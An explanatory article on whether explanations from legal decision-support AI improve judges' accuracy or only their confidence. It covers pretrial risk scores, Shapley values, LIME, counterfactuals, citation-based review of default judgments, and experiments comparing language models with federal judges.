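# Explainable AI for legal decision support: does it make judges more accurate or only more confident?

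## What AI decision support in court is and how its effect on a judge is measured

Legal decision support is software that gives a judge or court staff a score, a finding, a recommendation or a draft, but leaves the decision to a person. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, to check whether a creditor's papers are in order, and to research and draft. Many of these systems come with an explanation, which here means anything shown with the output to indicate why the software produced it or what supports it. Explainable AI is the field that builds and tests such explanations. For courts, the practical question is whether a judge who sees an explanation decides more cases correctly or only feels more confident about them.

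Many judges already use AI. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, 112 of whom responded in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Because fewer than one in four judges responded, the true rates could be much higher or lower.

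### The tools, and the hope behind explaining them

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that turns facts about a defendant into a score for reoffending or missing court. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses nine such facts, among them age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that supports the instrument, describes the procedure. Each factor carries points, and the points convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a hearing and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violent arrest. Each locality draws up a table that matches scores to release conditions, and the judge is free to depart from it. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, which is typical of these instruments. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions,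 found that most instruments in use rest on older statistical methods and that machine learning is rare among them.

Other systems check filings or predict how a case will end. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 debt cases a year in which the creditor has asked for a default judgment, a win granted because the defendant never responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with that court's judges and attorneys to build a "Default Assistant." It uses a language model to search the creditor's papers for evidence on seven requirements, such as whether the suit began within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it returns "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied," with a short explanation and a quotation that the reader can open in the original document. *Judge AI* (Posner and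 Saran, 2026) cites work by Menezes-Neto and Clementino in which language models predicted the results of Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts.

Other tools are general assistants for research and drafting. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reported on Learned Hand, a product that combines language models from several companies. Six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys were testing it to research law, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. Some uses are much smaller. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

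One Los Angeles judge, speaking to CalMatters, feared that courts would take the software's draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis." Researchers call this general tendency automation bias. Explanations are meant to counter it by showing judges what a recommendation rests on, so that they follow the good ones and reject the bad ones. Worledge and colleagues built their citations to let a reviewer check each recommendation quickly and catch mistakes.

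### One hundred decisions, counted several ways

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often conflate: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and how its advice changes a judge's decisions. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a tool can predict better than judges and still change nothing in court because judges ignore it. An explanation can affect a decision only when the judge receives the tool's advice, so its effect has to be measured in decisions made with that advice.

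Suppose a judge makes 100 decisions between two options, such as release or detain, with an AI recommendation for each. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. In one scenario the judge decides the cases with the recommendations alone, and in a second, independent scenario the same judge decides the same cases with explanations as well.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
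| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI (of 100) | 68 | 84 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 72 |
| Error-detection rate | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Over-reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under-reliance | 20 of 80 (25%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 80% |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. When there are only two options, a judge who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the correct decision, so the 72 correct decisions on the left are 60 correct recommendations accepted plus 12 wrong ones rejected. The 72 on the right are 68 accepted plus 4 rejected. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and the error-detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the judge rejects. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct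 recommendation.

After the explanations were added, the judge accepted 85% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones, up from 75% and 40%. The judge has nearly stopped telling good advice from bad, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would report that the explanations had no effect, and one who measured only agreement might report that they had built trust.

Accuracy stands still here by a coincidence of proportions. Acceptance of right advice rose by 10 percentage points, which on 80 cases gains 8 decisions. Acceptance of wrong advice rose by 40 points, which on 20 cases loses 8. Write *p* for the share of recommendations that are right, *a* for the share of right ones the judge accepts and *b* for the share of wrong ones the judge accepts. The judge's accuracy is then

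*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

If the judge behaved the same way but the AI were right 95 times in 100, the same explanations would raise the judge's correct decisions from about 74 to about 82. If the AI were right 60 times, they would reduce correct decisions from 69 to 59. An experiment's accuracy result therefore depends heavily on how many wrong recommendations the experimenters included, which is worth checking before trusting the result.

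Most of this research aims for complementary performance, in which a person with AI does better than either the person alone or the AI alone. The judge in the example doesn't achieve this in either case, because the judge's 72 with AI is below the 80 the AI gets alone, regardless of how well the judge does unaided.

That shortfall can look like both too little reliance on the AI and too much. A judge who scores 72 next to an AI that scores 80 would have done better by accepting all its advice, which looks like too little reliance. Yet with explanations, 16 of the judge's 28 mistakes came from accepting bad advice, which looks like too much. To resolve this, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their own first answer differs from the AI's. It compares that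 probability with the one for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and correctly weighs how likely each answer is to be right. The person's loss relative to this ideal has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, whatever the overall rate.

This measurement requires the judge's answer from before the judge sees the AI's. An experimenter can ask for that earlier answer, but an ordinary court file does not contain it. A person who accepts a wrong recommendation has not necessarily been careless, since sometimes nobody could have spotted the error from the materials. Worledge and colleagues therefore count an accepted error as over-reliance only where people in a comparison group without the assistant got the same requirement right.

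Confidence is how sure the judge reports being, and calibration is how closely that matches how often the judge is right. In the example, the judge without explanations reports 70% confidence on average and is right 72% of the time, so the two nearly match. With explanations, the judge reports 80% confidence but is still right 72% of the time. Comparing averages can miss poor calibration, because a judge who reports 72% confidence in every decision would match the average exactly without showing which decisions are more likely to be wrong. A stricter test groups decisions by reported confidence and checks whether, for example, 90% of those marked 90% are right.

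### Who says which recommendations were right?

These calculations require knowing which 80 recommendations were right. The standard for deciding that is the study's ground truth, and in law it is often the weakest part of the design.

The easiest requirements to check are those that anyone can verify in the file, such as whether the papers contain a sworn declaration. Even for these, Worledge and colleagues needed an elaborate labeling process. Trained law students annotated each case independently under written guidelines, and the final label was the majority of three. Before the tie-breaking third reading, the students agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 for the five requirements where the team could compute it, indicating moderate to substantial agreement.

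The team decided against using the court's own past rulings as the answer key, though this would have taken far less work, because shortages of time and staff may have shaped those rulings. Its audit supports this concern. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, so a program that approved everything would have scored 100% if the court's rulings had been the answer key. But 6 of those requests had defects that should have blocked judgment altogether.

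Researchers can check a risk score against whether the defendant commits another crime, but only if the judge released the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem, and it means that researchers cannot fill in a large part of the hundred-case table. They cannot observe the mistake when the software wrongly recommends detention and the judge agrees, or the judge's correction when the software wrongly recommends release and the judge refuses. The records of released people who look similar on paper cannot fully fill the gap, because judges also detain people for reasons that no database holds, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. Some researchers partly solve the problem by using courts that assign cases at random to stricter and more lenient judges.

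Researchers usually measure reoffending among released defendants by rearrests, which miss unreported crime and vary with how heavily a neighborhood is policed. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome measure. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not show whether a sentence was correct, because judges also weigh punishment and deterrence when sentencing.

Reversal on appeal is an official finding that a judge erred, but it is available only for appealed cases, and higher courts sometimes change their minds. In 2011 a trial chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, of aiding crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not shown that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. In 2014, in another case, the Appeals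 Chamber held that the law does not require specific direction. A researcher who scored the trial judges by reversal would have marked them wrong in 2013, even though the Appeals Chamber accepted their reading of the law the next year.

The remaining measure is agreement with experts, which is about as reliable as the experts' agreement with one another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. Whether a recommendation counts as an error can therefore depend on which of those judges assesses it.

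### When the model follows the law more closely than the judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran also used the Perišić appeal for their experiment. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given 31 US federal judges a lightly altered version of the case and asked them to uphold or overturn the conviction. They varied whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, and whether the precedent in the file favored upholding or overturning. Only the precedent was meant to have legal weight. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times.

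GPT-4o's rulings varied with the precedent, and sympathy for the defendant had no measurable effect on them. The judges were swayed by sympathy, with no measurable effect from precedent. They and the model differed most when a sympathetic defendant faced a precedent for conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A separate group of 91 law students decided much as the model did.

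GPT-4o was more accurate than the judges if the right answer is the one that precedent supports. But the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could depart from it without breaking any rule, and Posner and Saran conclude that no objective standard exists for saying who judged better. They lean toward the judges because the model resembled students, and few people think students make better judges than professionals do. That argument assumes that professionals are better, and a reader who thinks the job consists of applying precedent has no reason to accept it. The evidence also has limits. The study had only thirty-one judges across four versions, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents because it could not take them in whole. Newer models mostly showed the same pattern, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had the full text. Voting contrary to one's own written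 reasons is a mistake under any theory of judging, and three judges did so while working against a one-hour limit, whereas GPT-4o never did.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-5 a much more ordinary dispute, a car-accident case that 61 federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. The task was to choose between Kansas law, which capped the victim's damages, and Nebraska law, which did not. In half the versions, the case was heard in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the rest, it was heard in South Dakota, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the experimenters' designated answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

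A raw score like that can be misleading. An older model, GPT-4.1, scored 50%, almost level with the judges, by picking the parties' home state whatever the governing law was. The judges departed from the answer key in a different pattern. They tended to avoid the cap, perhaps because it left a badly injured woman with a third of her losses. They also departed more under South Dakota's flexible standard, matching the key about 45% of the time there and 77% in Wyoming, averaged over the four versions in each state. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota departures were all errors. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all happened there, which is a recognizable way to apply a test of significant relationships. In the Wyoming cases alone, the newer model's lead over the judges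 shrinks from 48 points to about 23.

The same doubt applies to any experiment on explanations. If this judge had received a recommendation for Nebraska law, read the reasons for it, and still applied Kansas law, the decision would be scored against the answer key as under-reliance, the rejection of a correct recommendation. But if South Dakota's standard leaves the choice open, the judge made no mistake.

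## How the main explanation methods work

The reasons shown beside a recommendation can come from very different procedures, and what a judge can learn from them depends on the procedure. A points table shows the arithmetic that produced the score, whereas a language model can write a fluent paragraph of reasons without access to that arithmetic.

### Scores that a judge can read directly

The Public Safety Assessment needs no separate explanation method, because anyone with its point tables can recalculate a score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's printed guide, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), gives the full tables. A reader could use them, for example, to score a 21-year-old charged with a nonviolent offense who has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years.

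| Fact about the defendant | Points toward missing court | Points toward a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 |
| Score from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

A third sum, for violent arrest, comes to 2 points, below the 4 needed for the flag to appear. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print the person's result on all nine factors and keep the three results separate. It also requires software to do the addition, because people make mistakes.

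Together, the point tables and the conversion table show the judge exactly how the recorded facts became this score. If the pending charge in the example went away, the total for missing court would drop from 4 to 3, but the score would stay at 4 because both totals convert to it. The total for a new arrest would drop from 7 to 4, lowering that score from 5 to 3.

The points are rounded odds ratios, which estimate how much each fact multiplies the odds of the outcome, according to Dr. Lowenkamp, a researcher quoted in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) report in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a study for the New Mexico courts, that the developers worked from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions.

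A fully visible rule can still fit a particular county badly. Severson and colleagues recount an earlier study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, in which the age factors had almost no relation to defendants' later behavior. A judge there who reads "22 or younger: 2 points" can see exactly where the points came from, but not that they predict little locally. Nor can a judge tell from the total how likely a defendant is to appear in court. In two other New Mexico districts, 90% of released defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court appeared as required, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest score, a 6.

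*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reproduces New Jersey's version of the local table that turns scores into release conditions. The table is a grid with the score for missing court on one side and the score for a new arrest on the other. Its cells range from release on a promise to return, through levels of monitoring, to the most restrictive options. A murder charge leads to "no release" whatever the scores. Judges, prosecutors and public defenders usually decide together what each cell recommends, guided by state law, local policy and what supervision the county can afford, so two counties can give a defendant identical scores and different recommendations. Counties can also disagree on what the grid is for. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* maintains that a grid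 should never include detention, because its purpose is to match conditions to people whom the judge has already decided to release. The point tables therefore explain only part of why the software recommended electronic monitoring, for example, and the rest of the explanation is a policy that local officials agreed on.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Machine-learning models can combine hundreds of inputs in ways too complex for anyone to follow directly. Feature attribution addresses this by assigning each input a share of the output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

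A hypothetical pretrial score has two factors, a past failure to appear and a pending charge. The score is 1 for a defendant with neither, 3 with only the past failure to appear, 2 with only the pending charge, and 6 with both. For a defendant with both, how much of the rise from 1 to 6 is due to each factor?

Each factor's contribution depends on which one is added first. Adding the past failure first raises the score by 2 (from 1 to 3), and the pending charge then adds 3. Adding the pending charge first raises the score by 1, and the past failure then adds 4. The Shapley method averages each factor's contribution over the two orders. The past failure gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 and the pending charge gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which together account for the whole rise of 5.

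For any number of factors *n*, the share of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only those factors are present. The right-hand bracket is what factor *i* adds to the output when the factors in *S* are already present. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two factors, that fraction is ½ each time, so the past failure gets ½(3 − 1) + ½(6 − 2) = 3 and the pending charge gets ½(2 − 1) + ½(6 − 3) = 2.

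The judge typically sees a bar chart or a list on screen, such as a starting value of 1, plus 3 for a past failure to appear and 2 for a pending charge, giving a score of 6. Lundberg and Lee showed that this way of dividing the score is the only additive one that meets three reasonable conditions: the starting value and the shares add up to the score, an absent factor gets nothing, and a factor's share does not fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

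Because the shares add up, they are easy to misread as points. In the toy score, which starts at 1, the past failure alone adds 2 and the pending charge alone adds 1. Those would make 4, but the two together give a score of 6, and the Shapley method splits the extra 2 evenly, for shares of 3 and 2. A judge who subtracts the pending charge's share would expect a score of 4 without that charge, but the real score would be 3. A different rule that simply adds 3 for the past failure and 2 for the pending charge produces the same chart.

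| | Neither factor | Past failure only | Pending charge only | Both | Shares when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 and 2 |
| Simple addition | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 and 2 |

Most real models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap by averaging over the cases in a dataset. The starting value is then the model's average prediction, and the shares compare this defendant with the average one. Suppose a points rule adds 3 for a pending charge and a third of defendants have one. The average contribution is 1 point, so a defendant with a pending charge gets a share of +2 and a defendant without one gets −1. A judge could mistake that −1 for a mitigating factor, although the rule never subtracts points.

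The number of possible sets also grows quickly. Nine factors make 512 sets and thirty make more than a billion, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Many versions assume that the inputs vary independently, so they run the model on combinations that hardly occur, such as a 19-year-old with a record that takes decades to build up. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a variant that computes the shares exactly in reasonable time for models built from decision trees.

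LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, was designed by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?* to work with any classifier. Given a document, the software makes thousands of copies with random words removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple additive formula to the results, limited to a handful of words, and counts copies closer to the original more heavily. The user sees those words with weights that show how much each pushes the output up or down for documents much like this one. In one demonstration, a model sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training, and LIME revealed that it relied on parts of message headers, such as the word "Posting." Unlike Shapley shares, LIME's weights need not add up to the model's output. They also depend on which random copies the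 software draws, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the resulting uncertainty.

### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation leaves the shares aside and gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. The idea as applied to automated decisions comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Formally, if *x* is the actual input, *f* the model and *y′* the output of interest, the software looks for the input *x′* that

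minimizes *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

where *d* measures how far apart two inputs are. The judge sees a sentence or a short list of changed facts.

Suppose the toy software recommends detention at a score of 4 or more. The defendant with both factors scores 6, so it recommends detention. Without the pending charge the score would be 3, and without the past failure it would be 2. Either single edit would change the recommendation to release, so the two counterfactuals are equally near and a fair explanation would give both. Under the simple-addition rule, removing the pending charge leaves a score of 4, so the software still recommends detention. Only removing the past failure, which lowers the score to 3, changes the recommendation. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish two rules that look identical in a chart of Shapley shares. However, they don't show the size of the score.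 A judge who learns only that the software would recommend release without the pending charge can't tell whether the defendant was barely over the threshold or far above it.

The explanation depends on the distance measure *d*, which somebody has to choose. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their college grade average, law school entrance exam score and race. For one student with an above-average predicted grade, they looked for the smallest change in these inputs that would bring the prediction down to the average. With plain squared distance, the college grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score hardly changed. For the same model and student, rescaling each input by how much it normally varies left the college grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

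For Black students, the smallest change that altered the network's output included changing their race to white, which showed that the network used race against them. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that a model ignores race, because each counterfactual covers only some of the ways the output depends on the input. A points table shows whether race is a direct input. The formula in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) uses neither race nor ethnicity, but it does use earlier felony convictions, which, as Yacoby and colleagues point out, fall disproportionately on defendants who aren't white.

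The Public Safety Assessment uses only nine factors, so software can find every near counterfactual by trying all the possible combinations. Yacoby and colleagues did this and kept the combinations that were one edit away from the defendant, were internally consistent and led to a different recommendation. They checked for consistency because some factors overlap, which makes certain combinations impossible, such as a felony conviction with no convictions. The researchers applied the method to the scores and the local grid together, so each counterfactual described a change in the final recommendation.

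Wachter and colleagues wrote about counterfactual explanations mainly for people affected by a decision, who may want to contest it or do better next time. A judge can use the same explanation to identify the fact that most needs checking. If the recommendation to detain depends on a pending charge, and the prosecutor dropped that charge last week, the judge needs to know. This use is not obvious, and when Yacoby and colleagues gave counterfactuals to eight sitting judges, the judges mostly dismissed them as being about some other defendant.

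### Explanations in legal form

Designers have built AI explanations that resemble the marked-up documents, precedents, arguments and written reasons judges are used to. Because these explanations look familiar, judges may overlook how differently the software produces them.

Some explanation methods highlight passages in the source text. In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) used a tool that summarizes the complaint that opens a civil lawsuit. The tool's neural network was trained on 800,000 court cases with summaries by professional editors. As the network writes, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each word of the complaint counts toward the next word of the summary. The tool displays the complaint beside the summary, shaded darker where the weights are higher. Other tools calculate the shading from Shapley values or LIME. With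 any of these methods, the shading shows which parts of the text the model gave the most weight. A dark sentence may have nothing to do with the summary, because no step checks whether it supports it. Nielsen and colleagues caution that the highlights are more likely to be wrong when the model's output is wrong.

Explanation by precedent uses a library of decided cases whose relevant facts people have coded. The software codes the new case the same way and looks for cases that share its facts. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes systems that return both matches with the same outcome and matches with the opposite outcome, as a lawyer would when distinguishing a precedent. For a defendant with both factors in the toy score, the judge might see one earlier case in which a court detained someone with both factors, and another in which a court released someone who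 had both but had turned himself in. This shows the judge how courts have treated people in a similar position, and the judge can decide which case is closer.

The quality of the matches depends on how well the facts were coded. CATO, an early system for teaching law students to argue, linked each coded fact to the legal issue it bears on, so a match reflected more than the number of shared facts. *JusticeBot* (2023) presents a tool for people without lawyers that shows how earlier decisions applied each legal test. The tool's developers had previously coded the facts of landlord-tenant rulings and found that a machine-learning model had trouble predicting new cases from them. One possible reason is that the codes left out some of what influenced the judges. If so, two cases can match on every coded fact and still differ in ways that affected the decisions. Software can also attach similar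 cases to a prediction that another model made without using them. Those cases may help with the law, but they don't explain the prediction.

Argument-based systems use small rules with exceptions. In the toy setting, one rule might be that a past failure to appear supports detention, unless the court sent the notice to the wrong address. That exception might not apply if the defendant heard the date in person. The software collects the rules that apply, works out which exceptions defeat which rules, and displays the arguments on each side, showing which remain undefeated. People can write such rules by hand, or an algorithm can extract them from past cases. *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments* (Bei, Pomerenke and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an extraction technique built for a small number of legal scenarios can also learn from much larger datasets. If the rules produce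 the recommendation, the displayed arguments are the computation itself, as with a points table, so a judge who knows that the notice went to the wrong address can identify the rule that should have been defeated and object to that step.

A language model can produce a display that looks the same by writing one paragraph for detention and one against it. This is a written rationale, and how it relates to the recommendation depends on what information the model was given. In a pipeline used by Lukassen and colleagues, a separate model forecasts a household's electricity use, and software computes the Shapley shares. A language model then receives the forecast, the inputs and the shares sorted by size, with instructions to explain them in at most six bullet points and 200 words. A similar rationale for the toy score might read: "The main reason for the high score is a past failure to appear,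 and a pending charge adds to the risk." This fairly describes shares of 3 and 2, but it omits the unusual fact that much of this score came from the two factors occurring together.

The explanation is less closely tied to how the recommendation was produced when the language model made the recommendation itself. When asked for reasons, the model generates more text by the same process that generated the answer, and nothing ensures that this text describes how it reached the answer. Worledge and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others showing that such explanations can be unfaithful. Human judges' written reasons can be incomplete in the same way, as in the war crimes experiment. A written rationale reliably provides only an argument for the recommendation. A judge can usefully test that argument, but it is easy to write a good argument for a wrong finding of fact.

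### Cited evidence, followed through a debt claim

A cited-evidence explanation ties each claim to a passage in the file or a legal source that the reader can open. A language model can easily add citations, but it is harder to make sure that each cited passage exists, says what the model attributes to it and is short enough for someone to read. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order by selecting passages from the sources first, grouping them, and then writing one sentence from each group. The selected passages then serve as the citations. On a question-answering task, the cited text behind each sentence averaged about 65 tokens (word fragments), compared with more than 2,000 for a method that cites whole documents. People checking the facts needed less than half the effort.

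The Los Angeles Default Assistant works in the same order, according to Worledge and colleagues. Its time-limit requirement has three parts: the complaint must give the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration must contain evidence of that date, and the creditor must have sued within four years of it.

1. It converts the scanned and typed PDFs in the case, about 55 pages on average, into text that preserves tables and headings, and stores each page separately. It then retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match a prepared query, here one about the last payment.
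2. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads those pages and copies out the quotations and tables needed to decide the point. From one complaint, it extracted a sentence giving the last payment as December 4, 2022.
3. Conventional text-matching software searches for each quotation in the case file, ignoring spacing and tolerating small differences. It locates tables by the values in them. Where it finds a match, it replaces the model's copy with the file's own wording.
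4. It discards any quotation or table that it can't find.
5. The language model receives what is left and writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied," with a short explanation that cites the surviving passages.

When the reviewer opens a citation, the software shows the original page and highlights the passage in blue if it can. A requirement fails if any part of it fails.

Suppose the creditor filed this suit on March 1, 2024. If the last payment was on December 4, 2022, as the complaint alleges, the four years end in December 2026 and the claim is in time. But suppose an account statement attached to the declaration records the last payment on December 4, 2019. The four years then ran out in December 2023, and the court should refuse judgment. The quotation from the complaint is still genuine and still appears on the cited page, but it proves only what the creditor alleged. The assistant looks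 separately for evidence in the declaration because only the account statement proves when the debtor paid.

The matching step catches quotations that the language model invented. It can't detect whether step 1 failed to retrieve the page with the account statement, or whether the model copied the right line but misinterpreted it. Worledge and colleagues found that retrieval rarely missed a relevant page in the 20 cases they used for development. Matching could also miss scanning errors. If the conversion software turned a blurred 2019 into 2022, the quotation would presumably match the converted text, and only a person looking at the page itself would find the mistake. Errors can carry over into later steps, which use facts that earlier ones identified.

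Citations help less when the software recommends "Not Satisfied" because it found no evidence. No passage can show that a document is missing. To check the recommendation, the reviewer has to search the file for the evidence, which is the work the software was supposed to shorten.

### Explaining the computation and supporting the conclusion

The Default Assistant's blue marking and the complaint tool's shading look similar on a screen but show different things. The shading displays numbers from inside a neural network. The blue marking shows a passage that the software found in the file, which the reader can assess without understanding neural networks. Worledge and colleagues chose their design with this difference in mind. They cited studies in which evidence that people could check reduced over-reliance, while explanations that gave hints about the model's reasoning could increase it.

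Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals all describe the model's computation. Researchers use technical tests to check whether these explanations are faithful to that computation, and an explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong. In the earlier example, the prosecutor dropped the defendant's pending charge last week. If the database still lists the charge, the toy score is 6 and the shares are 3 and 2, and both shares correctly describe what the model did with its inputs. But the score should have been 3 and the recommendation release. The mistake is in the court's docket, so a judge would have to look there to find it.

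Evidence has the opposite limitation, because it can support a finding without showing how the model reached it. An account statement showing a payment in 2022 supports the finding that the claim is in time, even if the model reached that finding for a bad reason, such as a tendency to approve suits by large creditors. The bad reason does no harm in this case but might in the next few thousand, and a court that wants to discover it has to study the model's outputs in bulk or examine its computation. The Default Assistant partly addresses this by giving the model only the surviving passages when it writes its answer, but it doesn't show how the model gets from those passages to the word "Satisfied".

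A case file can answer some of the questions a court puts to software, such as the date of a payment, but not whether a defendant will return for trial, which hasn't happened yet. A docket entry can confirm that a charge is still pending, and a validation study can give the appearance rate for people with the same score, but there is no passage a judge can read that shows this defendant will miss court.

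## Technical tests and expert ratings of legal explanations

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, usually by changing a model's input and watching the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

The simplest test is to remove text. Suppose a tool predicts that an appeal will fail and highlights two sentences as the reason. If those sentences drove the prediction, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, and running the model on them alone should give much the same prediction. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses both checks, known as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But if the file states a fact twice, deleting one mention may change nothing even though the model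 used the fact.

### Deleting passages from Swiss and Strasbourg cases

*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) compared the passages that influenced judgment predictors with those that lawyers considered important. The predictors were versions of BERT, a language model much older and smaller than today's chatbots. They read the facts of a case and predicted whether the Swiss Federal Supreme Court would approve or dismiss it. Two law students and a lawyer studied 108 cases in full and marked the passages in the facts that supported or opposed the court's judgment. For 74 of these cases, the researchers created about 28,000 altered versions by deleting one to four sentences at a time, and recorded whether the model's confidence rose or fell. If deleting a passage lowered confidence, they counted it as supporting the prediction.

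The models agreed poorly with the experts. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed passages and false alarms, were 15 to 27 for supporting passages in German, 40 to 49 in French and 11 to 20 in Italian. The French scores are highest only because supporting passages were much more common in the French test set. Randomly labeling half of all deletions as supporting would score about 16 in German, 44 in French and 4 in Italian, so some of the French models did worse than guessing.

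Models that predicted better didn't reliably agree more with the experts. In German, adding machine-translated cases to one model's training data raised its prediction score from 68.7 to 70.6 but lowered its score on supporting passages from 27 to 22. Deleting text shows what a model responds to, whether or not a lawyer would approve, so these low scores reflect how the models make predictions. The scores would be low even if every explanation shown to a user were faithful to the model.

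Santosh and colleagues also replaced the lower court's name in each case with that of another lower court. The name took up about 7 words in a document of 350 and should have had no bearing on the appeal. Changing it flipped up to about 5% of predictions in either direction, depending on the model and language.

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, examined a BERT model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used two methods to score how much each paragraph of the facts mattered to the model, and compared the scores with the paragraphs that the judges referred to in their rulings. The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one custody case, the model correctly predicted that the Court would find no violation of the right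 to a fair trial. The paragraph that one method ranked first supported that outcome, but the one it ranked second supported finding a violation.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then erased legal concepts from the model's internal representation of each case, one concept at a time. Its predictions barely changed. There may have been little to erase for many concepts, because a classifier had trouble finding them in the representation. Either way, the model made little use of those concepts, and the researchers concluded that such predictors are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The model also did poorly on the part of the task that most resembles judging, identifying only about 10% of the claims that the Court had considered and rejected.

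### Does the law a model cites affect its answer?

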